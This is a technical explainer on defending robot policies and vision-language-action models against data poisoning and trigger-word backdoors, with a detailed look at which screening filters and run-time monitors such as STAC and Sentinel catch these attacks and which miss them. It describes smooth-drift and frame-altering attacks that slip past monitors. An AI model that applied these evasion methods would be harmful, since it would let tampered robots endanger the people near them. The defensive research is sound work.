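# Defending robot learning against poisoned demonstrations and adversarial perturbations over whole trajectories

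## How robot policies learn, and why attacks on them unfold over time

Robot learning replaces hand-written control rules with a controller trained on data. This controller, called a policy, takes what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles, often a written instruction) and returns the robot's next action. Engineers train it on recordings of people performing a task, or let it practise and reward it for succeeding. An attacker can plant a fault in the policy by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. A perturbation attack instead alters the camera image or the instruction while the robot is working, and can mislead even a sound policy. Both attacks also work on image classifiers, which assign one label to one picture, but a robot is harder to protect because each action changes what it observes next.

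### From observation to return

At each time step *t*, the robot receives an observation, which shows only part of the true state of the world, and takes an action. The world then moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. An attempt's sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, or episode. Each step has a reward, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of 1 when the goal condition holds and 0 otherwise.

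Most large robot policies never train on that return. They learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on demonstrations, usually recordings of a human operator steering the arm. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the loss for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, as

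$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\ell)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\tau$ a demonstration of $T$ steps, $\ell$ its instruction and $\theta$ the policy's parameters. The term inside the sum is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action $a_t$, given everything observed so far. Training raises that probability for whatever action was recorded. The loss doesn't measure whether a demonstration is good or bad, so a poisoned episode gets the same weight as a clean one.

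The sum also runs over the demonstrator's observations, and a deployed policy soon has different ones. A small error moves the arm to a place that no demonstrator visited, the policy is less reliable there, and the next error tends to be larger. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, met this problem on tasks such as opening a condiment cup, where an error of millimetres means failure. (Theorists have bounded how fast such errors can grow with the length of the episode.)

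Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the return directly. In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator or on hardware, collects rewards and updates, so it learns from the consequences of its own mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past actions and their rewards. It cannot try new actions during training, but it can use the rewards to favour the better actions in the log. An attacker can falsify these rewards as well as the rest of the log.

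### Acting without looking

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem of compounding errors by making the policy decide less often. Their method predicts a chunk of *k* future actions from one observation, which divides the number of decisions in an episode by *k*. Action chunking spread quickly through robot imitation learning.

A robot need not execute every action its policy predicts. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) distinguishes the prediction horizon *H*, the length of the chunk, from the execution horizon *s*, the number of actions the robot carries out before it switches to a new chunk. A common choice is *s* of about *H*/2. A larger *s* makes the robot slower to respond to anything new, while a smaller *s* makes it jerky because successive chunks may follow different plans.

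A large model can take many control steps' worth of time to compute one prediction. Black and colleagues cite a VLA model, π0, that targets 50 control steps a second, so a 50-step chunk covers one second of motion. They also report that even a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, needed 321 milliseconds per prediction, or about 16 steps at that control rate.

Li and colleagues call the interval between observations a visual "blind spot". The term is slightly too strong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that local feedback and safety monitors may keep running during the interval, although new images cannot change the planned motion unless something interrupts it or the policy generates a new plan. The blind spot is also partly a design choice. Zhao and colleagues queried their policy at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions, though Black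 and colleagues warn that such averages are not always valid actions. Researchers are still working to shorten the interval, but *πR²* (2026) shows that larger models take longer per call, so the robot can replan less often.

### How a millimetre becomes five centimetres

How a policy encodes its actions determines whether small errors add up within a chunk. An absolute action is a target position, while a relative action, or delta, is a change in position. Within a chunk, a delta can be step-wise, measured from the previous predicted position, or chunk-wise, measured from the robot's position when the chunk began.

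Take step-wise deltas and let every step carry the same error of 1 mm in the same direction. The position after each step is the previous position plus the delta, so the errors sum:

$$50 \times 1\ \text{mm} = 50\ \text{mm} = 5\ \text{cm}$$

A 1 mm error at any single step doesn't look wrong, because the arms that Zhao and colleagues used have a specified accuracy of only 5 to 8 mm. But 50 such errors in the same direction add up to 5 cm, which is enough to make the gripper miss the object. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm would partly cancel and leave the gripper about 7 mm off after 50 steps (the square root of 50).

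Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *SilentDrift* and add that monitors would easily catch an error as crude as a constant offset.

It also works only under conditions that many robots do not meet. The robot must execute all 50 steps; if it takes a new observation after 25, the drift is 2.5 cm and the policy has a chance to correct it. The deltas must also be step-wise. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* that if the prediction noise across a chunk of *k* steps has total size at most δ, step-wise decoding can inflate it to about (2*k* + 1)δ/π, a factor of 32 for *k* = 50. Absolute and chunk-wise actions do not inflate it. On a real arm, chunk-wise deltas also outperformed step-wise ones by about 10% on average.

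That choice keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. A poisoned policy can still aim 5 cm to the left, since any encoding can represent that offset, but the full 5 cm then appears in an individual target, where a defender has a better chance of seeing it.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

Defences differ mostly in what they assume the defender has, and this in turn depends on where the attacker got in.

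| The attacker controls | The defender may hold | The defender usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The whole dataset, the training process, sometimes a small trusted set | Knowledge of which episodes are clean |
| A pretrained model | The model's weights, a simulator, clean demonstrations of the defender's own task | The original training data |
| Observations at run time (images, instructions, sensor readings) | The weights and internal features, past clean episodes for comparison, other sensors | Time to deliberate before the arm moves |
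| Actions on their way to the motors | The command the policy issued, joint sensors that report the motion that followed, a simulator | A trustworthy path from policy to motor |

These threats overlap in practice. A hobbyist who downloads a public checkpoint and fine-tunes it on a community dataset is exposed to the first two at once. A company that rents its policy through a remote service may not have the weights.

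The assumptions in the middle column need checking for any proposed defence. Li and colleagues describe one run-time monitor that learns what normal motion looks like from successful demonstrations, and another that reads the policy's internal features. If the demonstrations are poisoned, the first monitor may learn to treat the poisoned behaviour as normal. A customer who cannot see inside the model cannot use the second. The assumption of clean data needs the most scrutiny, because a defence against poisoning that relies on it comes close to assuming there is no poisoning.

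### Three bad episodes among 320

An experiment on a real robot arm suggests how little poisoned data may be enough for an attack. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used SmolVLA, an open-source model that *SmolVLA* (2025) introduced for cheap hardware. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) describes it as a compact vision-language backbone, of the 500-million-parameter class, with a separate network for actions. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square.

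Bühler and Schutera recorded 400 demonstrations and held back 80. They trained one model on the remaining 320, a second on the same 320 plus one poisoned episode, and a third on the 320 plus three poisoned episodes. The poisoned episodes paired a trigger word in the instruction with one fixed arm position. They then tested each model in 120 trials, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with instructions containing the trigger word.

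| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0.0% |

Poisoning three episodes, under 1% of the training set, made the arm lock into the fixed position every time it was given the trigger word. A behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears is called a backdoor. An owner who tests the robot only with ordinary instructions sees nothing unusual.

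The top row of the table weakens the result somewhat. The unpoisoned model also did much worse when its instruction contained the trigger word, presumably because the word was unfamiliar, so poisoning does not explain part of the drop in the rows below. The clean success rate is also modest, and 30 trials narrow it only to between a third and two thirds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of ten percentage points from poisoning. It tested only one task, one model and one trigger word. SmolVLA output absolute joint positions here, so the arm froze, and the experiment provides no evidence for slow drift.

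Average prediction error can miss an attack that makes a robot fail its task. Bühler and Schutera compared the models' predicted joint angles with the recorded ones on the held-out episodes, using a scale where 1 is the smallest average error in the study and 0 the largest. The model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger, even though the trigger cut success on the arm from about 50% to 6.7%. The third model's frozen arm stretches the scale, which hides small differences near the top.

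### Measuring attacks and defences

The clean success rate is the share of tasks a policy completes without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker achieves their aim. Li and colleagues also define a performance drop rate, which is the fall in success rate under perturbation divided by the clean success rate. The trigger word gives the unpoisoned SmolVLA a performance drop rate of about 44%.

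The same case shows how an attack success rate can mislead. If the attacker only wants the robot to fail, the attack counts as successful in 72.2% of triggered episodes even when the model is unpoisoned. A poisoned policy's rate therefore means little without the rate for a clean policy given the same input.

The usual metric for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked case above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not specify the threshold for raising an alarm. The false positive rate, the share of clean cases that the detector flags, depends on that threshold and on whether a case is a single decision or a whole episode. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of individual decisions will, if its errors are independent, raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of clean episodes of 50 decisions.

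Much of the evidence on VLA attacks comes from simulation, especially the LIBERO benchmark by Liu and colleagues. LIBERO contains 130 tabletop tasks with written instructions, divided into four suites. Three suites have ten tasks each and vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal. The fourth has 100 tasks that mix these variations. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators. An episode succeeds when the objects meet a list of logical conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate, so an arm that swings wildly on the way to the plate can still succeed.

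High LIBERO scores are now common, but they show less than they seem to. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes them largely to memorised training configurations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports policies that keep grasping after the target object is gone, or follow almost the same path when the instruction is gibberish. In its tests of 17 policies on eight held-out tasks, clean success rates reached 98.5%, but success fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points when conditions changed during the episode. Those changes included moved objects, camera faults and disrupted actions, none of them chosen by an adversary. An attack that lowers a policy's LIBERO success rate by 25 points therefore does about as much harm as these changes did on average.

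### What a sample-by-sample filter misses

A defence that checks each image, or each pair of observation and action, separately can catch blatant corruption, but it can easily miss the drift in the example above, which is easier to detect by averaging over many steps. Suppose that clean steps scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A bias of 1 mm is half a standard deviation, and a filter strict enough to catch it in a single step would also reject a large part of the clean data. If the steps are independent, the average of 50 has a standard deviation of only 0.28 mm, so the same bias stands out at 3.5 standard deviations. Real motion is correlated from step to step, so the true gain from averaging is smaller.

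Some attacks leave each individual sample looking normal. Li and colleagues describe a poisoning attack that keeps the recorded action labels intact and relies on small irregularities that do harm only in sequence, so a filter that checks labels will not detect it. The SmolVLA poison was crude by comparison, but it is also easiest to detect over time, because an arm at rest is unremarkable in one frame and very odd for fifteen seconds. Single samples can also be uninformative after deployment. Once a robot has strayed, its camera images are genuine and each further action may be a reasonable response to them. With a backdoor, no sample is abnormal until the trigger appears, so backdoor detectors have to probe the policy instead of waiting.

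Checking longer stretches of a trajectory delays detection at run time. At 50 steps a second, a monitor that needs 50 steps to reliably detect a bias of 1 mm per step takes one second, and by then the gripper is already 5 cm off.

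## Screening demonstrations before training

A recorded demonstration usually includes camera video, joint positions, motor commands, a written instruction and a success or failure label. This information overlaps, so the commands should explain the motion, and the video should show the task named in the instruction. Before training a policy on a demonstration, a defender can check that its parts agree and compare it with physical limits and other recordings.

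### Four checks on a recording

| Check | What goes in | Score | What the defender rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic limits | Recorded positions over time | Peak velocity, acceleration and jerk | Episodes that exceed a set limit |
| Agreement between action and state | Each state, action and next state, plus a reference model of the robot | Gap between the recorded and the predicted next state, added up over steps | Transitions or episodes with unusually large gaps |
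| Agreement between instruction, video and outcome | Instruction, video, final state | A vision-language model's judgement of whether they match | Episodes that show a different task, or a failed one |
| Comparison with other demonstrations | All episodes of the same task | Distance from the rest of the group | Outliers |

The kinematic check takes the least computation. The defender differentiates the recorded positions once for velocity, twice for acceleration and three times for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose an edit starts adding 1 mm to every step at 50 steps a second. Speed rises by only 5 cm a second, but because it rises within 20 milliseconds, the acceleration is 2.5 m/s² and the jerk is 125 m/s³, which reveals the edit. But differentiating also magnifies noise. Position readings that scatter by a tenth of a millimetre produce jerk readings that scatter by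 about 56 m/s³, so the limit on jerk has to be well above that.

An edit that builds up gradually leaves no such spike. Xu and colleagues report that *SilentDrift*, whose motion is meant to look smooth, reached an attack success rate of 93.2% in simulation, measured as a performance drop rate with the trigger present, with under 2% of the data poisoned. They report no result from a screening filter. A table in their appendix lists the attack as passing a "Kinematic Sensor" check and human replay, but gives no thresholds or detection rates. They also tested an abrupt version of the attack, which worked about as well as the smooth one. A kinematic filter might stop the abrupt version, but an attacker could switch to the smooth one with little loss of effectiveness.

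Checking whether the recorded motion matches the commands looks more promising against this attack. Both *SilentDrift* and the trigger-word attack on SmolVLA reuse existing recordings and change the action labels, so the video still shows the arm's original motion. If a model predicts the next position from the current one and the command, its prediction should differ from the recorded position. This is inferred from how the poisoned episodes are built, not from an experiment, and it would not hold if the attacker made new recordings of the altered motion.

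Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested a check of this kind. Their target was a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Developers use such models to plan actions, generate training data or evaluate policies. The victim fine-tuned its world model on 5,000 recorded transitions, and the attacker could falsify the next state in up to 10% of them. The defender's reference model had trained on a million clean transitions. At each step the detector computed

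$$x_t = \lVert z_{t+1} - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t, a_t) \rVert$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed encoding of the state, $a_t$ the action and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's prediction. A single large gap may be chance, so the detector used CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of how far the gaps exceed their normal level. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Hu and colleagues calibrated on clean trajectories.

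On a simulated pushing task, the detector had an AUROC of 0.864 against crude falsification, though at the chosen threshold it caught only 40% of poisoned cases and flagged 6% of clean ones. Against changes about the size of the model's ordinary prediction error, AUROC fell to 0.509, close to chance. This stealthier attack was fairly mild. It cut the return on the pushing task by 8%, less than random falsification did, and the largest cut across twelve tasks was 25%. Less cautious attack settings generally did more damage. Discarding the fifth of transitions with the largest gaps during training increased the damage on a walking task, perhaps because it removed clean data.

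A trajectory stores each state twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next, so comparing the two copies would expose a change to only one of them. An attacker can also change both copies to avoid detection by this check. Hu and colleagues tried this with 5% of transitions altered, and the return on the walking task still fell from 868 to 784. They altered encoded states in simulation, and have only preliminary evidence that the attack carries over to raw observations.

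Checking the video against the instruction requires a model that can reliably identify what the robot did. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on 90 generated videos of a robot arm picking up an object, ten for each of nine objects. The model labelled 60 correctly, with accuracy ranging from 10% for a fork to 100% for a bottle of oil. Ten videos per object is a small sample, and real recordings could be easier to label because generated videos contain glitches that may confuse the model. The outcome is simpler to check in a simulator, where the final position of every object is available. On real hardware, the person who supplied the episode usually also marks whether it succeeded.

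Filters that compare demonstrations with one another favour whatever most operators did, which is sometimes the wrong behaviour to keep. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) recorded people tucking a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the bin's weight without changing its appearance, and sliding stopped working. DemInf, an existing filter that favours predictable demonstrations, rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low quality, and policies trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

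### Scoring a demonstration by its effect

CUPID ranks demonstrations by their effect on the policy, whatever they look like. This is a form of data attribution, which estimates how a trained model would change if one piece of training data were missing. Retraining the policy once per demonstration would give a direct answer at enormous cost. Influence functions approximate it from a single trained policy:

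$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi; \pi_\theta)$$

Here ξ is a demonstration, ℓ its behaviour-cloning loss, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss and $J$ the policy's expected return. The last two factors, with the minus sign, give the direction in which the parameters would move if training put slightly more weight on ξ. The first factor converts that movement into a change in return. A negative result means the demonstration hurts the policy.

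Nobody can compute $J$ directly on a real robot, so Agia and colleagues estimate its gradient from trial runs:

$$\hat{\Psi}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau^i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau^i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

The policy runs *m* times, and each run $\tau^i$ of $T$ steps scores $R = 1$ for success or −1 for failure. For every action $a'$ in a run and every action $a$ in the demonstration, $\Psi_a$ estimates how much $a$ raised the probability of $a'$. Demonstrations rank higher if they made actions in successful runs more likely, and lower if they made actions in failed runs more likely. The curator drops the lowest-ranked demonstrations before retraining. Agia and colleagues used 100 trial runs in simulation and 25 on a real arm.

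In the bin task, the original policy failed every trial under the changed weight, while policies retrained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Another real-robot task more closely resembles a backdoor. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either upwards or sideways depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, sideways pulls were more common against a white background, and the policy learned to pull sideways when the background was white, even when that knocked the upper book down. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

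That correction worked because the white background was present in the trial runs, whereas a backdoor's trigger is normally absent. Without the trigger, the VLA-Adapter model that Xu and colleagues poisoned succeeded in 95.3% of episodes, against 96.6% for the clean model, a difference too small to detect reliably in 100 trial runs. Attribution might even rate the poisoned demonstrations as helpful, since most of their actions are ordinary ones that contribute to success. Attribution becomes more useful once someone has recorded a triggered failure and can trace it back to the training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024), a method from outside robotics, starts from a poisoned model's anomalous predictions and uses influence functions to find the training examples behind them.

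Other curation methods for robots also use policy performance to select demonstrations. Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), trains a classifier to separate successful from failed trial runs, then uses it to remove unreliable-looking chunks or whole episodes from the original demonstrations. It needs examples of both outcomes, so it could not run on the bin task. *DataMIL* (2025) uses datamodels, which learn to predict a policy's behaviour from the choice of training data, but this takes several times as much compute as training on the full dataset. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) and *ATHENA* (2026) use influence functions, and *ATHENA* is designed for datasets that cover many tasks.

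CUPID's main experiments cover uneven quality, brittle strategies and accidental correlations, but not deliberate poisoning. The closest test is in *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which added faulty demonstrations to sets of 100 and measured how well influence scores identified them. *IF-CPS* adapted the scores to control systems by giving weight to safety violations, early errors and errors that the system's dynamics amplify. With 10% of the demonstrations faulty, AUROC was 0.92 for a heating and ventilation controller, compared with 0.50 for ordinary influence functions. For a simulated pendulum, it was 1.00 at both 5% and 10%.

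The results were uneven, though. On a cart balancing a pole, the adapted scores reached 0.90 at a 10% fault rate but only 0.45 at 5%, about the same as random guessing. Each figure averages three runs of a very small simulated controller. The faults also visibly harmed ordinary operation, so we can learn little from them about triggers. Even the lowest fault rate was well above the share of poison in the attacks on SmolVLA and LIBERO policies.

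Rejecting good demonstrations by mistake can also hurt performance, and how much depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations sufficed for a simple lifting task, but removing almost any demonstration lowered success on a task that required fitting a part precisely, so a strict filter would do much more harm there.

### Safe recordings, harmful training data

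All of these methods assume that the policy will train on the recordings the defender has checked. But a developer can give a world model a few frames and a prompt to generate demonstrations that no operator performed, and the policy may train on those instead.

Rathbun and colleagues consider a data provider who supplies safe, competent demonstrations but subtly alters the video frames. The recorded actions are unchanged, so a kinematic filter would not detect the tampering. A policy trained directly on these demonstrations would behave properly, but a world model that uses the frames as a starting point may generate a robot doing something dangerous, such as putting a metal fork on a plate that will go in the microwave, even though the developer's prompt named a safe object.

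Their tests used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a publicly available world model, with nine dangerous objects and 20 generated videos per object in each condition. Averaged over the objects, the share of videos showing the dangerous act was:

| Camera position | Vague prompt | Specific prompt | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 42% | 26% | 1% |

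A developer can reduce the risk by writing specific prompts and using familiar camera views, but the provider chooses the scene and camera position, and can choose unfamiliar ones. Cosmos's own guardrail stopped none of the attacks and let through a plain request to pick up a handgun.

Rathbun and colleagues have so far produced a backdoored policy from altered frames only in small reinforcement-learning tasks. In one task, where a simulated agent had to get around a wall, they altered 5% of the starting states used to train the policy inside a world model. In the real simulator, the policy then moved in the attacker's chosen direction when the trigger was present and solved the task normally otherwise. They could not train a VLA model in the same way, because the generated videos showed impossible grasps and objects appearing from nowhere, and the software that recovers actions from video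 was too inaccurate. Better world models would remove that obstacle for both developers and attackers.

Conventional simulators have a related weakness. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered only the invisible shapes that a physics engine uses to compute contact, and the success rate on a real robot fell by an average of 61.67 percentage points across three objects.

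### What provenance would add

On this evidence, screening can catch abrupt motion, crudely falsified states and some demonstrations that degrade ordinary behaviour. It probably also catches old footage that has been given new action labels. It will probably miss poisoning that consists of a few smooth, consistent episodes and affects behaviour only when a trigger appears. Screening the original demonstrations also cannot establish that data a world model later derives from them is clean.

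Screening is harder at scale. The community collection on LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, contained 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes, and Bühler and Schutera calculate that poisoning 1% of it would take about 230 episodes. That is roughly five datasets of average size, which one contributor could upload. If a filter caught all 230 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean episodes, about half of its roughly 460 alarms would be false, though a person could still replay all the flagged episodes. Real filters will miss some poisoned episodes, and Bühler and Schutera leave open how few an auditor could detect.

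Provenance records would help screen episodes whose content looks normal. A useful record would identify the operator and the robot, include a cryptographic fingerprint of the raw files, and list every later edit. For generated data, it would also identify the world model, the prompt and the source frames. The fingerprint would show whether someone had changed a file after recording. If the originals were on file, a search for duplicate frames could also find footage reused with different actions, as in the SmolVLA attack. These records matter most for pooled collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which according to Li and colleagues combines about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

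A fingerprint does not protect against a provider who alters the frames before signing them, which is the case Rathbun and colleagues study. The record then helps only after someone finds a bad episode. At that point, the owner can trace everything else from that provider, including the generated data, and retrain without it.

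## Checking whether successive action predictions agree

A defender who never saw the training data can still watch the actions a policy predicts while the robot works. If the robot executes only part of each action chunk before the policy predicts the next one, the old and new chunks both predict actions for some moments. A sharp disagreement between these predictions may mean that the policy is failing.

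In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), a detector that compares successive action predictions. STAC is one half of Sentinel, a monitor that raises an alarm during an episode. They designed Sentinel for ordinary failures and tested it only on those, so their results don't show how well it would detect an attack.

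### Two predictions for the same moment

If a policy predicts *h* actions and the robot executes *k* of them before the next prediction, the two predictions share *h* − *k* time steps. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, *h* was 16 and *k* was 8, so the last eight actions of one prediction covered the same time steps as the first eight of the next.

Comparing just two chunks would raise many false alarms. Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies, which generate a chunk by gradually refining random noise, so the same image can lead to different chunks. If some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that is working properly may go left in one sample and right in the next. STAC therefore samples a batch of 32 or 256 chunks at each decision, depending on the task, and compares successive batches as distributions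 over the time steps they share. The robot executes only one chunk from each batch.

One measure of the difference between two batches is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat{D} = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,b)], \qquad \kappa(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are action sequences from the earlier batch, $b$ and $b'$ are from the later one, and κ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two sequences move apart. The constant β sets how quickly κ falls. The distance is zero when the sequences are as similar across the batches as they are within them.

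For a small example, let the batches share a single action, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and set β to 1.

| Earlier batch | Later batch | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 1.96 |

If the policy keeps predicting both options, the distance is zero, even if the sampled action the robot executes switches sides. Settling on one side gives a moderate distance, and a complete reversal gives a large one. Agia and colleagues also tried both directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and found that it performed about as well.

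### From distances to an alarm

STAC adds up the distances over the episode. After *j* comparisons, at time $t = jk$, the score is

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

where $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the earlier chunk's distribution over the shared steps and $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is the later chunk's. The sum can reveal a policy that is slightly too jittery throughout, even if no single distance stands out.

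To set the alarm threshold γ, the defender runs the policy until it has *M* successful episodes and sorts their final scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where δ is the false alarm rate the defender will accept. With 50 episodes and δ = 5%, this is the 49th score.

Say the 49th score is 3.5 and a typical successful episode adds 0.1 at each of 25 to 30 comparisons. A jittery policy that adds 0.2 each time sets off the alarm at the 18th comparison. A policy that adds the normal 0.1 but never finishes the task also sets it off, at the 36th, only because the episode has run so long.

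This method of calibration, known as conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee. For a new successful episode from the same distribution as the calibration episodes,

$$P(\eta_t > \gamma \text{ at any time } t) \le \delta$$

Distances are never negative, so the score never falls, and if it crosses the threshold at any time, the final score is also above it. The final scores of the old and new episodes are independent draws from one distribution, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ. The probability that the score crosses the threshold at any time during the new episode is therefore also at most δ.

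The guarantee has limits, most of which Agia and colleagues state. It holds on average over possible calibration sets and may fail for a particular one. A 5% bound requires at least 19 successful episodes, and they had only ten on the real robot. When they tried to save effort by calibrating on the training demonstrations, false alarms rose significantly. Most importantly, the bound covers only false alarms in familiar conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that STAC will detect a failure. A poisoned policy can pass calibration while its backdoor is dormant, and the bound then gives the defender no information about episodes in which the trigger appears.

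### Sentinel's results on ordinary failures

Some policies fail even though their successive chunks agree, for instance by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which receives a video of the episode so far, a description of the task and the time remaining, and assesses whether the robot is still on track to complete the task. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, so the researchers queried it only twice per episode, while STAC ran at every decision. An alarm from either the model or STAC stops the robot.

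Besides PushT, the researchers tested the monitor on two simulated tasks for a pair of mobile arms (closing a box and covering an object with a blanket) and on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. To cause failures, they changed the size of objects or moved them to places the demonstrations did not cover. The table gives the share of failures each part of the monitor caught and the share of successful episodes the full monitor wrongly stopped.

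| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both | False alarms, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close box, erratic motion | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Close box, steady lack of progress | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Cover object, steady lack of progress | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Push chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The last row is based on ten failures and ten successes. The vision-language results also depend heavily on which model is used. GPT-4o did well on the box and chair tasks but flagged 95% of successful episodes on the object-covering task, so for that task the researchers took a majority vote over three prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may well be more consistent.

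STAC compared favourably with other detectors on erratic motion. On PushT, it was the only one with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) above 90%. Detectors that measure how unfamiliar an image looks flagged every successful episode with an unusually sized box, because they respond to unfamiliar scenes whether or not the policy is failing. A simpler consistency check, which compares the executed chunk with the nearest one in the new batch, flagged 73% of those successes. Other methods came close to STAC on the box task, though, including one that measures how well the policy can reconstruct its own actions from the previous state, which had 95% accuracy against STAC's 96%.

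STAC's detection rate also depends on how often the robot predicts. On PushT, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions between predictions, 78% with four and 61% with two, since little changes in two steps and even a failing policy's predictions look alike. But if the robot executes its whole chunk before predicting again, STAC has no overlap to compare. The step-by-step drift behind *SilentDrift* does the most damage in that setting, so a defender who wants to use STAC there must first make the robot predict sooner.

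### Later failure detectors

Sampling 256 chunks at every decision takes computing power that some robots lack. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which avoids this sampling by computing a score from the current observation. Its best version learns to map observations from successful episodes to ordinary random noise. If a new observation maps to noise of unusually large magnitude, it is probably unlike those the policy was trained on. The alarm threshold varies over the episode because a score that is normal during a grasp may be alarming during a simple reach. The paper reports faster and more accurate detection than STAC.

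*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if both recent observations look unfamiliar and the sampled actions have high entropy. Entropy stays low when the samples cluster around a few clear options, such as picking up one of three blocks, and rises when they scatter. Across five tasks, two of them on real robots, FIPER had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the FAIL-Detect score and 0.68 for STAC.

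Römer and colleagues also found a weakness in STAC's running total. Totals worked much better on tasks where failed episodes lasted far longer than successful ones, which suggests that they partly measure elapsed time, as the 36th comparison in the example above does. A score over recent decisions gives an earlier warning. With such a score, STAC's balanced accuracy was 0.71 on PushT and 0.48 on a block-sorting task, the latter no better than chance.

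The threshold behind FIPER's 0.78 has no guarantee on false alarms, and it flagged 35% of successful episodes, some of them in deliberately unfamiliar conditions. A stricter threshold with that guarantee flagged 16% of successful episodes, but it caught 72% of failures, down from 91%. *Rewind-IL*, a 2026 paper on policies that predict action chunks, combines failure detection with a way for the robot to resume from another state.

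These failures came from accidental changes of the kind a robot meets in a home or a factory: resized blocks, a rope with a different starting shape, a crumpled towel. In one FAIL-Detect test, a person pulled the towel while the robot was folding it, which disturbed the task but was not an attempt to fool the detector. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that includes Sentinel, likewise presents monitoring as a response to variability, distribution shift and compounding errors.

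### Wrong but consistent

If the poisoned episodes were smooth, a backdoored policy's successive predictions will probably agree even while the trigger is present. For example, if the trigger adds 1 mm to the left at every step, the old and new chunks both include that bias at each time step they share, so it cancels out when STAC compares them.

STAC would even more clearly miss the failure of the poisoned SmolVLA arm, which froze when its instruction contained the trigger word. If a policy predicts the same joint positions every time, the distance between successive predictions is near zero, lower than in a normal episode, and STAC doesn't flag low distances. Sentinel's vision-language model would have a better chance of detecting that the arm wasn't moving.

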